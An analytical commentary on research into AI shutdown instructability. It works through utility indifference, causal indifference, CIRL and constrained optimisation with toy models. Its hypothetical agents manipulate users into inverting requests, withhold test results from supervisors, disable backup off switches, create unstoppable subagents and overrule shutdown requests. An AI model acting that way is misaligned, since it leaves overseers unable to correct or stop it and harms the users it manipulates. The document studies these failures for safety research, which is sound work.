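Shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction, even for vigilance-preserving changes (Proposition 15). The counterexample is the bot that manipulates people and inverts their requests. Carey and Everitt suppose that people stop caring about the conversation and only want the bot to obey them, but still make the same requests. Their printed formula for the new utility does not produce the figures they report, but scoring obedience +1 and disobedience −1 does.

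| | l = 0 | l = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request after manipulation | Carry on | Stop | |
| What the bot does | Stops | Carries on | |
| New utility | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| New utility under forced shutdown | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The bot disobeys everyone, so its expected utility is −1. A forced shutdown gives half of the people what they asked for, so it has a higher expected utility of 0, which makes the bot obstructive. The change preserves vigilance because only the people with l = 1 need a shutdown, and they request it. After the same change, the respectful bot would get a utility of +1 with everyone.

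A person who cares only about obedience is unusual, but more ordinary changes have a similar effect. Suppose people keep the same values but become immune to the manipulation. They now ask to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them, so they are vigilant. The bot still inverts every request, so it continues with the people it harms and stops for the people it could help. Its expected utility is −1/2, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

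An aligned agent can also become obstructive without manipulating anyone. The update agent that watches the warning light itself and ignores its supervisor is an example. During an audit, the company wants no changes to its servers, and any update, sound or faulty, now costs it 20. Every night the supervisor asks the agent to stop, but the agent still installs an update whenever the light is off, which is 90% of nights. This costs the company 18 a night on average, while an obedient agent would have cost it nothing.

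Carey and Everitt say that in real applications, an aligned agent would typically infer people's preferences from past interactions or other data. This works until the preferences change. A person can usually express the change at once by making a different request, but an agent that relies on old evidence has to find out some other way.

Aligned agents might still be non-obstructive under some other restriction on how people can change. Carey and Everitt point out that instructable agents would then be non-obstructive too, because every instructable agent is aligned. So instructability protects people against every kind of change that alignment does, and Proposition 15 shows that it protects them against more.

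### Changes of mind that the agent has prevented

Restricting the theorem to vigilance-preserving changes also has a drawback. Suppose a chatbot currently benefits all its users but persuades them never to ask it to stop, whatever happens. It would obey if anyone asked. Because nobody needs to ask now, all the users are vigilant, and the bot is non-obstructive for all vigilance-preserving changes.

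If the conversation later became bad for some of these people, they would continue it because the bot has talked them out of leaving. But such a change does not preserve vigilance, so it does not count against the bot. Counting only changes that preserve vigilance was meant to avoid blaming an agent for carelessness it did not cause, but here the bot escapes blame even though it made people careless in advance.

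Turner's version would rule out this bot, because it compares how well people could pursue a different goal with the AI on and off, including the AI's influence on them. But it may also count people's own mistakes against the agent. To separate the agent's influence from those mistakes, one would have to check whether people would still have been vigilant after the change if the agent had not influenced them. Carey and Everitt's model can represent this check because it includes the path from D1 to H, but their definition of a vigilance-preserving change does not require it.

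### Which property implies which

The table uses "non-obstructive" to mean non-obstructive for all vigilance-preserving changes.

| If a policy is | is it also | Assumptions or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned? | Yes, with no further assumptions (Proposition 9). Weak instructability is enough. |
| Shutdown aligned | Sure to keep the human vigilant? | Yes, with no further assumptions. |
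| Shutdown aligned | Beneficial? | Yes, if it is cautious (Proposition 8). |
| Shutdown aligned | Weakly instructable? | Yes, if it is cautious, D2 determines shutdown, the repaired uncertainty assumption holds, and the agent has no relevant information that the human lacks (Theorem 10, repaired). |
| Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive? | Not always (Proposition 15). The bot that manipulates and inverts is a counterexample. |
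| Obedient and sure to keep the human vigilant | Non-obstructive? | Yes, and the converse also holds (Theorem 14). |
| Non-obstructive | Shutdown instructable, and so beneficial? | Yes, if it is cautious. The indispensable server agent is a counterexample without caution. |
| Beneficial | Shutdown aligned? | Not always. The bot that respects people but never stops averages 0 and harms half of them. |

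## Utility indifference and causal indifference

An agent that earns reward by carrying on has a reason to avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt analyse four algorithms for building more controllable agents, two of which remove this reason. Utility indifference compensates the agent for whatever reward it loses when someone asks it to stop. Causal indifference scores the agent as though its behaviour had no effect on whether anyone asks it to stop.

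Neither algorithm needs a description of what the human values. This is much of the appeal of corrigibility in general, which Nayebi (2026) calls a more "universally neutral" target than the whole of human value. But Carey and Everitt's proofs that the two algorithms work assume that the human remains vigilant, and vigilance depends on what the human values.

### Paying the agent for a shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010 and later worked with Soares and colleagues on applying it to a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button but has no incentive to prevent or cause a press.

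The method uses two rewards. The task reward, R^N, measures how well the agent does its normal job. The shutdown reward, R^S, replaces it when the human asks for shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's version, R^S is 0 if the agent stops and −k if it keeps running, where k is a penalty the developer chooses.

With only these two rewards, the agent would still prefer not to be asked to shut down. In the earlier example, where shutdown is worth 0 to the agent, manipulating the programmers lowers the value of carrying on from 10 to 9 but raises the agent's expected reward from 5 to 8.1.

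Utility indifference adds a correction to the agent's utility whenever there is a shutdown request. The correction equals the utility the agent expects without a request minus the utility it would otherwise expect with one. If the agent behaves normally, the correction is 10, so it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it manipulates the programmers, the correction is 9 and it expects only 9, so manipulation now lowers its expected utility by 1.

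In general, the algorithm has three steps. Let π1 be the agent's rule for D1 and π2 its rule for D2. H is 1 without a shutdown request and 0 with one, so multiplying by H or 1 − H selects the right reward.

1. For each π1, find the best rule for D2, which maximises E[H R^N + (1 − H) R^S]. Call it g(π1).
2. Calculate the payment f(π1) = E[R^N | H=1] − E[R^S | H=0], assuming that the agent follows π1 and then g(π1).
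3. Choose the π1 and π2 that maximise E[H R^N + (1 − H)(R^S + f(π1))].

To see what this does to the agent's first decision, let p be the probability that nobody requests a shutdown. The agent can influence p at D1 but not at D2, which comes after the request. Once π1 is fixed, so is the payment, and the agent can do no better at D2 than follow g(π1). Its expected total is then

p E[R^N | H=1] + (1 − p)(E[R^S | H=0] + f(π1)).

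Substituting the formula for f(π1) cancels the shutdown reward and leaves

p E[R^N | H=1] + (1 − p) E[R^N | H=1] = E[R^N | H=1].

At D1, the agent therefore maximises its average task reward in the cases where nobody asks it to stop. This objective no longer depends on the probability p, so the agent gains nothing merely by making requests rarer or more common. Soares and colleagues proved this in their original paper. The agent still has a reason to obey at D2, because the compensating reward is the same whether or not it obeys, and it loses k if it disobeys.

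Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm has R^N instead of R^S in the last step, and Carey repeats this in his thesis. As printed, it rewards the task at D2 even after a shutdown request, so a chatbot rewarded for talking time would never stop. With R^S, the algorithm behaves as they describe in the text.

### Influencing who asks

Carey and Everitt say that a utility-indifferent agent lacks an incentive to control the shutdown request. The algebra supports this for how often people ask, but not for who asks. E[R^N | H=1] is an average over the people who let the agent continue, and the agent can raise it by changing who those people are.

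Suppose the chatbot's reward is the number of hours that people talk to it. If the bot continues, people harmed by the conversation will talk for two hours, perhaps because they find it hard to leave, and everyone else will talk for one. If the bot respects people, only those who benefit let it continue, so its average reward when it continues is 1. If it manipulates them, they make the opposite requests, so only those it harms let it continue, and the average is 2.

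A utility-indifferent bot will therefore manipulate users and then obey them, which gives the users an expected utility of −1/2. It does this even though manipulation itself brings no reward and half of the users ask it to stop whether or not it manipulates them.

This happens because the algorithm conditions on the absence of a request, which is evidence about the person, just as a healthy lawn was evidence about the sprinkler. The bot would not have this incentive if people's reasons for asking were unrelated to how long they talk.

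### Scoring the agent under imposed requests

Carey and Everitt trace causal indifference to Jessica Taylor's post *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), which was already about its flaws. The method chooses the policy that maximises

E[R^N | do(H=1)] + E[R^S | do(H=0)].

The first term is the agent's task reward if an experimenter prevents everyone from requesting a shutdown. The second is its shutdown reward if the experimenter makes everyone request one. Because the experimenter sets H, the agent's choice at D1 cannot affect it. The method therefore leaves out the causal path from D1 to H but keeps the other effects of D1, and it needs no compensating reward.

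In the example with the two-hour talkers, the bot would talk to everybody under do(H=1), for an average of 1.5 hours. Under do(H=0), it would stop and get 0. Its total is the same whether or not it manipulates anyone, so it no longer gains by changing who asks it to stop.

But it gains nothing by respecting people, either. The same is true in the original chatbot model if the reward is s, which is 1 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. Both methods then give an obedient bot a score of 1 whether it respects people or manipulates them. The bot's choice between the two is arbitrary unless manipulation makes it better or worse off in some other way.

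### A subagent that nobody can stop

Causal indifference has a clearer advantage when the agent has to prepare for shutdown. Suppose an agent can delegate some of its work to a subagent at D1. Delegating raises the agent's task reward from 1 to 1.1, but nobody can stop the subagent, so S can no longer be 0.

A utility-indifferent agent compares 1.1 with 1 and delegates. A larger penalty would not change its mind, because the payment reimburses it in full. After delegating, it gets −k when someone asks it to stop, so the payment is 1.1 + k, and its total after a request is

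−k + 1.1 + k = 1.1.

Under causal indifference, delegating scores 1.1 − k. Not delegating scores 1, since the agent can then stop and avoid the penalty. The agent therefore refuses to delegate if k is greater than 0.1.

Other preparations for shutdown work the same way. Suppose the wire from the off switch is broken 2% of the time, and checking it reduces the agent's task reward by 0.01. A utility-indifferent agent won't check, because at D1 it counts only the cases without a request, where the switch makes no difference. A causally indifferent agent expects to lose 0.02k if it doesn't check, so it will check if k is greater than 0.5.

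The server agent that does not read its messages at night is a similar case. Nobody sends requests at night, so a utility-indifferent agent has no reason to read messages then if doing so lowers its utility at all. Causal indifference imposes requests on night shifts too, which make up a third of all shifts. If reading messages at night lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, it will read them whenever k/3 is more than 0.01. Causal indifference can therefore produce full obedience, while utility indifference can guarantee obedience only on distribution.

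Soares and colleagues knew that utility indifference does not stop an agent from creating subagents that resist shutdown. They concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements.

### People who wanted to stop but could not

Imposing H=1 creates a situation in which people may have wanted a shutdown but their request never got through. A causally indifferent agent plans for this situation even if it hardly ever occurs.

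In an example from Taylor's post, people who find that the button won't depress may use bombs to stop the AI instead. The AI therefore prefers a policy that prevents this, for instance by psychologically manipulating them. One could tell people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. Taylor attributes the problem to the AI ignoring most of the actual probability, which gives it odd beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions.

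The chatbot illustrates this if people can also pull its plug. Under do(H=1), half of them want to stop, and they pull the plug when the bot keeps talking, so its expected talking time is only 1/2. Disabling the plug in advance would raise this to 1, so the bot does so if it can. In reality, the bot still stops when people ask, so they may never notice that the plug is disabled, but they have lost their backup in case the bot malfunctions.

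A utility-indifferent bot that respects people has no such motive, because it considers only the people who actually let it continue, and they don't want to shut it down. So a causally indifferent bot is better at preparing for shutdown requests, but it is not better in every respect.

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes a related flaw in indifference methods. The AI is indifferent between people changing its goal and people trying and failing to change it. In the second case, people would probably panic and try again, so planning for it can lead to odd behaviour. The post argues that the AI should instead be indifferent between worlds in which people *choose* different goals for it.

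### What the guarantees assume

Carey and Everitt prove that each method produces an instructable agent under certain assumptions. According to Proposition 16, utility indifference returns a weakly shutdown instructable policy, for some choice of k, if:

1. The human is vigilant whenever the agent's first decision maximises its task reward in the cases without a request.
2. After any such first decision, the agent is still able to obey every request that actually occurs.
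3. Under every policy, there is some chance that the human requests a shutdown and some chance that they do not.
4. Every policy is cautious.

Proposition 17 says that causal indifference returns a fully shutdown instructable policy, again for some choice of k, if:

1. For every large enough k, the policies with the highest score ensure vigilance and are cautious.
2. At least one policy is obedient.

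Utility indifference needs the third assumption because its compensating reward includes an average over cases with a shutdown request. If the agent could lock its supervisor out of the control room, there might be no such cases, and the reward would be undefined. Causal indifference doesn't need this assumption because it sets the request by intervention, whether or not people would make one.

The subagent example shows how much the two methods' assumptions about obedience differ. Utility indifference fails there because the agent prefers to delegate and cannot obey afterwards. Causal indifference requires only that at least one obedient policy exists, and one does because the agent can choose not to delegate.

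Neither method encourages caution, so both proofs assume it. If the indispensable server agent's new tools improved its task reward even slightly, they would have raised its score under either method, because neither score includes the harm that a shutdown would do to the company.

Of the three conditions, the proofs therefore derive only obedience, and they do so by making the penalty k large. If the agent knows it has received a request, any positive penalty is enough, but a garbled message requires a larger one. Suppose carrying on is worth 1 to a utility-indifferent agent if nobody asked it to stop, and the agent thinks there is a probability q that somebody did. The expected value of carrying on is then (1 − q) − qk, so the agent stops if q is greater than 1/(1 + k). It stops when q is above 10% if k is 9, and when q is above 0.1% if k is 999. A larger penalty brings the agent closer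 to perfect obedience but also causes more needless shutdowns.

Vigilance is the most important assumption. Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption because it connects the agent's indifference to the human's ability to make the right request. But vigilance depends on the human's true utility, U, which appears in neither reward. There is no general reason to expect an agent that is indifferent to shutdown to leave people well informed or free from manipulation.

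This assumption fails even for the original chatbot if its reward is talking time. Respecting people and manipulating them tie for the highest score, and the assumption has to hold for every policy with that score. So the two propositions are more useful as a checklist than as a reason to trust either method. A developer who could show that people will remain vigilant would already have solved much of the problem.

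### Manipulation that both methods reward

Carey and Everitt also give an example in which both methods lead to manipulation, but their equations do not match their description. For instance, half of the operators in the description would prefer the AI to continue, but in the equations continuing harms everyone. Carey's thesis reprints the equations uncorrected. The version below changes the rules for the request, the shutdown and the human's utility to fit the description.

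- The operator's preference, l, is 0 if they are better off with a shutdown and 1 if they are better off without one, with equal chance.
- At D1, the AI manipulates the operator (d1 = 1) or does not (d1 = 0).
- A second fair coin, ε, determines whether manipulation would work on this operator.
- The request is h = l OR (d1 AND ε). OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and AND gives 1 only if both are.
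- The AI sees the request and chooses d2, and the shutdown event is s = d2.
- The operator's utility is u = s(5l − 4). Carrying on therefore brings +1 if l = 1 and −4 if l = 0, and stopping always brings 0.
- The task reward is R^N = γd1 + s, with γ above 0, and the shutdown reward is R^S = −s.

Without manipulation, operators request a shutdown exactly when they need one. Manipulation leads half of those who need a shutdown not to request it. The results below assume that the AI obeys every request.

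| Operator | Probability | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a shutdown, resists manipulation (l = 0, ε = 0) | 1/4 | Asks to stop, u = 0 | Asks to stop, u = 0 |
| Needs a shutdown, gives in to manipulation (l = 0, ε = 1) | 1/4 | Asks to stop, u = 0 | Lets it continue, u = −4 |
| Does not need a shutdown (l = 1) | 1/2 | Lets it continue, u = +1 | Lets it continue, u = +1 |
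| Average | | +1/2 | −1/2 |

A utility-indifferent AI maximises E[R^N | H=1] at D1. It always continues when nobody asks it to stop (H=1), so this expectation equals γd1 + 1. Manipulation (d1=1) raises the expectation from 1 to 1 + γ, so the AI manipulates.

A causally indifferent AI makes the same decision. If it obeys, its task reward under do(H=1) is γd1 + 1, and its shutdown reward under do(H=0) is 0. Its total reward is again 1 if it does not manipulate and 1 + γ if it does.

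Both AIs then obey every request they receive, and stopping them does no harm. But a quarter of operators fail to request a shutdown that they need, so neither AI ensures vigilance. The average operator gets −1/2 and would have been better off with an AI that shut down at once. The methods are still better than no safeguard, because an AI that only maximised R^N would manipulate every operator and never stop, for an average of −3/2.

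Raising the penalty for disobedience would not help, because these AIs never disobey and so never incur it. The problem is γ, which represents any benefit from manipulation other than avoiding shutdown. For example, the flattery that keeps people from leaving a chatbot might also sell them subscriptions. Indifference removes the incentive to manipulate people to avoid shutdown, but even a tiny γ is enough to make manipulation worthwhile.

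If a developer subtracted more than γ from the reward whenever the AI manipulated someone, the AI would choose to respect people under either method. But the developer would need a way to recognise manipulation, and a developer who had one could penalise manipulation without using indifference.

### No reason to inform the human

Indifference is also a weak remedy for an agent withholding information. If the update agent that withholds its test results gets a reward of 1 for each update installed, it ordinarily gains 0.1 a night by withholding them, because it avoids a shutdown one night in ten. Either indifference method removes this gain.

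But suppose that writing a report lowers the agent's score by 0.01. Neither method rewards the agent for reporting, because its score does not depend on whether the supervisor decides well. So it stays silent. If the company loses more than 9 from a faulty update, a supervisor who lets the silent agent run is not vigilant.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that causal indifference does not give the agent an incentive to inform the human properly. They suggest that developers could use indifference to reduce the incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine an AI system's internal workings, to detect lies. They also suggest training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans, or having other AI systems debate the merits of those plans in front of the human. Such training would give the update agent a reason to write its report if the reward for doing so were greater than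 0.01.

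## Methods that use the human's values: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and constrained optimisation

Neither indifference method gives an agent a reason to help people decide well. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed, addresses this by making the human's welfare the agent's goal without first telling the agent what the human values. Constrained optimisation, the one new algorithm in *Human Control*, lets the agent pursue any reward but considers only policies that meet the three conditions of shutdown instructability.

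### Maximising a utility that the agent cannot see

Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, E[U], where U depends on values, l, that only the human knows. The agent starts with a probability for each possible l and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind the approach: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

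If an update agent with this goal could tell from its own tests which updates were faulty, it would skip them, and the company would get 0.9 a night instead of 0.4. It still wouldn't have to report the faults, because skipping a faulty update achieves as much as letting the supervisor block it. But if it didn't know how much the company minded a particular fault, it would have a reason to ask the supervisor.

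CIRL's designers must supply a model of how people with different values behave, though they do not have to write down the human's values. Without this model, the agent could not learn anything from watching people. Most objections to CIRL concern errors in the model.

### Why an uncertain agent waits

The argument that CIRL leads to control comes from the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human's decision. Let u be the plan's value to the human, which the robot does not know exactly, and let q(u) be the probability that she allows a plan of that value. Acting at once is worth E[u] and switching off is worth 0, so the robot's incentive to wait is

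Δ = E[q(u)u] − max(E[u], 0).

Suppose the update agent cannot see the warning light but its supervisor can. An update is sound with probability 0.9. A sound update is worth 1 and a faulty one is worth −5, so installing without asking is worth 0.4 a night on average. If the agent waits and the supervisor blocks exactly the faulty updates, the average rises to 0.9, so Δ is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A rational human blocks a plan only when it would harm her, so the agent never loses by letting her decide.

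This works only if her decision carries information. If lightning shut the agent down on one night in ten, regardless of the update, accepting that risk would be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, compared with 0.4 without it, so the agent would protect itself if it could. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent that treats its goal as settled sees human intervention in much the same way, as outside interference with no corrective value.

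Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate these two effects in a formula. If the robot's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[q′(u)] − |μ| P(overruled).

Here q′(u) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's value, and P(overruled) is the probability that she goes against the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the robot's expected loss if her interventions were random. The other term is the expected gain from her knowledge, which approaches zero as the robot becomes certain of the plan's value.

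The agent's confidence therefore matters as much as the human's reliability. Suppose the supervisor makes the wrong decision one time in ten, for sound and faulty updates alike. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.76, compared with 0.4 for installing without asking. But if the agent's own tests make it 99% sure that tonight's update is sound, installing without asking is worth 0.94 and waiting only 0.886, so the agent bypasses the supervisor even though she is as reliable as before.

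Simply making the robot less certain would not fix this. A robot that knew nothing about people's preferences would not know which plans to propose, and this would be a bigger problem the more options it had. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that a useful robot needs a fine balance between too much certainty and too little.

The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources instead, and then decide whether to go ahead.

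### When CIRL leads to shutdown alignment

CIRL aims at shutdown alignment, the property of stopping whenever a shutdown would be better, whether or not anyone asks. In Proposition 18, Carey and Everitt say that it achieves this if:

1. By the time of D2, the agent can tell exactly what the human's values are.
2. D2 determines whether the agent shuts down.
3. The human never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better.
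4. Apart from the human's values, the agent observes everything that the human's request depends on.

The printed proof uses the same undefined symbol as the proof of Theorem 10, but a simpler argument works if D2 affects the human only through shutdown, as it does for the chatbot. At D2 the agent either stops or continues, whichever has the higher expected utility. It knows at least as much as the human, and its choice always takes effect. It therefore does at least as well as a forced shutdown in every information state the human can reach, which is all that alignment requires.

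This argument holds without assuming that people never make needless requests. Adding that assumption also gives obedience on distribution. If nobody asks the agent to stop when continuing would be better, the agent can infer from a request that it has nothing to gain by continuing, so it stops, except perhaps when the two options are equally good.

The original chatbot can work out the user's values exactly. It knows whether it has manipulated the user, so it can infer their values from their request (l = m XOR h). Respecting the user and obeying their request then ties for the highest score with manipulating the user and doing the opposite of what they request. CIRL rules out manipulating and obeying, which indifference allowed, but it doesn't favour a bot that people control over one that overrules every user.

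Carey and Everitt suggest that CIRL can lead from shutdown alignment to weak instructability through Theorem 10. That theorem requires the agent to be uncertain about the human's values, whereas Proposition 18 requires it to know them. The agent can meet both conditions if it learns the values from an honest request, as the respectful chatbot does. If it learns them some other way, it can be aligned while ignoring requests.

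### Overruling people who make mistakes

A robot can sometimes serve a fallible human better by ignoring her orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how this develops over many rounds. In each round, a human who knows her own preferences orders an action, and a robot that is still learning those preferences decides whether to comply. Three of the four authors had also designed the off-switch game.

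If the robot's model is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and the two are the same only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the human. If she gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot will eventually obey 90% of her orders. Its deference is therefore temporary, and it eventually gains more by overruling her if her judgement is worse.

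Milli and colleagues present this as a reason not to make robots blindly obedient. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. But they warn that the robot's advantage can turn into what they call "rebellion regret" if its model is wrong.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots that had the wrong idea of which features of an action mattered to the human. Robots that overlooked some of these features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a model with too many features rather than too few, and erring on the side of obedience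 for now.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports some debate about whether ignoring a shutdown command from a fallible human is a feature or a bug. Distinguishing shutdown from other orders resolves some of the disagreement. Instructability only requires an agent to obey requests to stop, so a robot could correct a mistaken coffee order and still be instructable. Its owner would lose only the benefits the robot could have provided by ignoring her needless requests to stop. If stopping is harmless, those requests would not reduce her utility below zero.

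### Errors that a request cannot correct

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues for calling it a bug. People most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, and the fault may lie in the model the agent uses to interpret the request.

In his example, an AI system chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to everyone, and a risky one, worth 2 to half of the people and −50 to the other half. With probability 0.9, the AI has the right reward function. Otherwise, a sign error makes it value the risky action at +54 for the people it harms. A faulty AI takes the risky action regardless of instructions, because it calculates that everyone gains. In 5% of all cases, someone therefore receives −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% bring at most 2 each, so the average is at most −0.6.

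An off switch makes no difference if the AI can decide whether to respect it. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to stop on request, the human can order the safe action and request a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one. She gets 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. In the terms *Human Control* later introduced, this AI is obedient, the human is vigilant and stopping is harmless, so she benefits even if the AI has the wrong goal. This fails if the AI can get around the switch, as it does in another version of the game.

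The earlier theorems do not cover this example because they assume that the agent correctly infers the human's values. Carey thinks this assumption is unrealistic, because reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable and real systems will rely on approximations that may contain mistakes. He would prefer a system that follows shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works correctly.

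Milli and colleagues had already proposed a partial answer. Their robot obeys every order for an initial period and records how often its own model would have led it to do the same. If the model would often have led it to act differently, the robot concludes that the model is probably wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were missing.

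This check would probably catch the sign error if people could first give the AI some practice orders. A person harmed by the risky action would order the safe one every time, and under the faulty model nobody could want that. But the check would miss an error that affects only situations that did not come up in practice. Carey argues more generally that a system which handles only some kinds of error will be incorrigible with respect to the rest. This seems right, and it favours an off switch that works whatever the agent believes, even for an agent that is good at learning what people want.

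### A wrong belief about manipulation

An agent can also be wrong about how its own behaviour affects people. Carey and Everitt give an example in which this error leads CIRL to do harm, but their printed payoffs do not produce the results they report. With those payoffs, an agent that manipulates people can never do worse than a shutdown, whereas they report an expected utility of −2/3.

A small change to the chatbot has the intended effect. Suppose that manipulation makes a conversation slightly more enjoyable, perhaps because it includes flattery, so that

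u = s(2l − 1 + 0.1m).

The bot gives probability p to manipulation reversing everyone's request, as in the original example, and probability 1 − p to manipulation having no effect on requests. The table shows the expected utility of three policies. No other policy ever does better than the best of these three.

| Policy | If manipulation reverses requests | If it has no effect | What the bot expects |
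|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and invert | +0.55 | −0.45 | p − 0.45 |
| Manipulate and obey | −0.45 | +0.55 | 0.55 − p |

A CIRL bot manipulates and inverts if p is above 0.95, and manipulates and obeys if p is below 0.05. In between, it respects and obeys people.

Suppose p is 0.99, but in fact nobody is susceptible. Everyone then asks for what is good for them, and the bot does the opposite, which gives an average of −0.45. The bot passed up a guaranteed 0.5 because it expected 0.54.

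Users' requests to stop cannot correct the bot's mistake, because half of the users ask to stop whether or not the manipulation works. When a user who is having a bad time asks the bot to stop, it concludes that they are enjoying themselves and carries on. It could discover its error only from other evidence, such as how people feel afterwards.

If the bot is right that manipulation works, people get +0.55, but it still disobeys everyone, so it is not instructable. If a bot is instead confident that manipulation has no effect, and it is right, its flattery misleads nobody, it obeys every request, and it meets all three conditions. If it is wrong, the people harmed by the conversation don't ask it to stop, and the average is again −0.45.

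The middle range supports the defenders of CIRL, since a bot that is unsure enough about manipulation respects people. But the range depends on how much people enjoy being manipulated. If the bonus is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the bot respects people only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Respecting and obeying brings +0.5 whichever belief is correct, so a designer who did not trust the bot's beliefs would do better to require that policy from the start.

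### Maximising a reward within the three conditions

For any reward R, constrained optimisation returns the policy with the highest E[R] among those that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious.

Suppose R is talking time, s, in the original chatbot model. The table shows which of the eight policies qualify. Caution excludes none of them.

| After the request, the bot | Talking time | If it respects people | If it manipulates people |
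|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 1/2 | Qualifies | Fails vigilance |
| Does the opposite | 1/2 | Fails obedience | Fails obedience |
| Never stops | 1 | Fails obedience | Fails obedience and vigilance |
| Always stops | 0 | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The algorithm therefore chooses to respect people and obey them. Manipulating people and obeying them would bring just as much talking time, and either indifference method chose between the two policies arbitrarily. Here the vigilance requirement rules out manipulation, because manipulated people would not leave conversations that harm them. Keeping the bot under control halves the talking time it could get by never stopping.

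By Proposition 19, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy if any policy meets the three conditions. This needs almost no proof, because the algorithm considers only policies that satisfy the definition. The returned policy is also beneficial, by Proposition 6.

The reward can be anything, even the exact opposite of the human's utility. With R = −U, the chatbot would stop immediately, because that is the worst outcome for people that the conditions allow. Their utility would be 0, the neutral level.

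The method can still produce manipulation that the definition permits. Suppose the reward is s + γm, so the bot earns γ for manipulating someone. If γ is below 1/2, the bot still respects people and obeys them. If γ is above 1/2, its best permitted policy is to manipulate everyone and then stop. This does no harm in this model, because people's utility is zero once the bot has stopped.

Carey and Everitt do not say what should happen if no policy qualifies. An agent that always stops is obedient and ensures vigilance, so this problem arises only if the agent cannot reliably stop or if stopping does harm regardless of what the agent does beforehand. A company that has already dismissed its engineers might face this problem. It would have to make shutdown safe by other means, such as rehiring them, before the algorithm could return a policy.

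A more common problem may be that the only policies that qualify are useless. In the example of the update agent that cannot see the warning light, the tired supervisor misses one warning in ten. If the agent can't make her more attentive, it has to stop every night to ensure vigilance, and the company gets nothing. If it carried on under her imperfect supervision, the company would average +0.85 a night. A practical version of the algorithm would probably have to tolerate a small failure rate, and one could use the bound (δ + η)ℓ to decide how small.

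### The utility function inside the conditions

The more basic difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility, so the algorithm needs an accurate model of the world and of what is good for the human to check whether a policy meets them. Carey and Everitt point out that anyone with such a model could instead build an agent that maximises U, and would have much less need for instructions. Instructability would still protect people who later change their minds.

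They add that Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to remain safe despite errors, including errors in its utility function. Constrained optimisation remains safe in this sense when R is wrong, but it can fail completely when U is wrong. Suppose the chatbot's designers enter U with the wrong sign. The algorithm then treats the people who benefit from the conversation as the ones who should ask to leave, and these are exactly the people who do ask to leave when the bot manipulates them. Manipulating and obeying therefore passes the test of vigilance, while respecting and obeying fails it. The algorithm chooses to manipulate and obey, which has a true utility of −1/2 and is among the worst policies available.

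However, the algorithm does not require full knowledge of U, because vigilance depends only on whether carrying on is better or worse than stopping, given what the human knows. In the update example, one has to know that a faulty update is worse than none, but not how to rank sound updates.

Estimates can also safely err in one direction. If the designers underestimate the value of carrying on and are right about the value of stopping, anyone who counts as vigilant by their estimate really is vigilant, though she may request more shutdowns than necessary. For caution, it is safe to underestimate how well people would fare after a shutdown. The circularity is therefore a decisive objection to running the algorithm exactly as written, but a weaker one to approximating its conditions pessimistically.

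### Approximating vigilance

Carey and Everitt list several existing methods that might approximate vigilance or caution without full knowledge of the human's values. They test none of them, but the definition specifies precisely what each method should achieve.

Debate between AI advisers, explained plans and interpretability tools could all help with vigilance by giving the human better information before she decides. None of them makes the agent obey. They help with caution only if someone raises the consequences of a shutdown early enough to change what the agent does at D1.

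Explained plans have some theoretical support from Garber and colleagues' result about assistants that can pass on everything they observe. Debate depends less on the agent's willingness to inform the human, since an opposing adviser can bring up what the agent leaves out. Interpretability tools might reveal that the agent knows about a fault, but the human would still have to judge how much the fault matters and act on it.

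Better information can also make the formal target harder to reach. When the update agent withholds its test results, its supervisor is vigilant without ever objecting, and the company averages +0.4 a night. If two advisers debate each update, the debate reveals every fault, but the supervisor acts on a fault only four times in five. She therefore lapses on 2% of nights, so the agent no longer ensures vigilance, even though the company's average doubles to +0.8. A developer who chose methods only by their effect on P(C=0) would reject the debate, so developers should also consider the human's expected utility.

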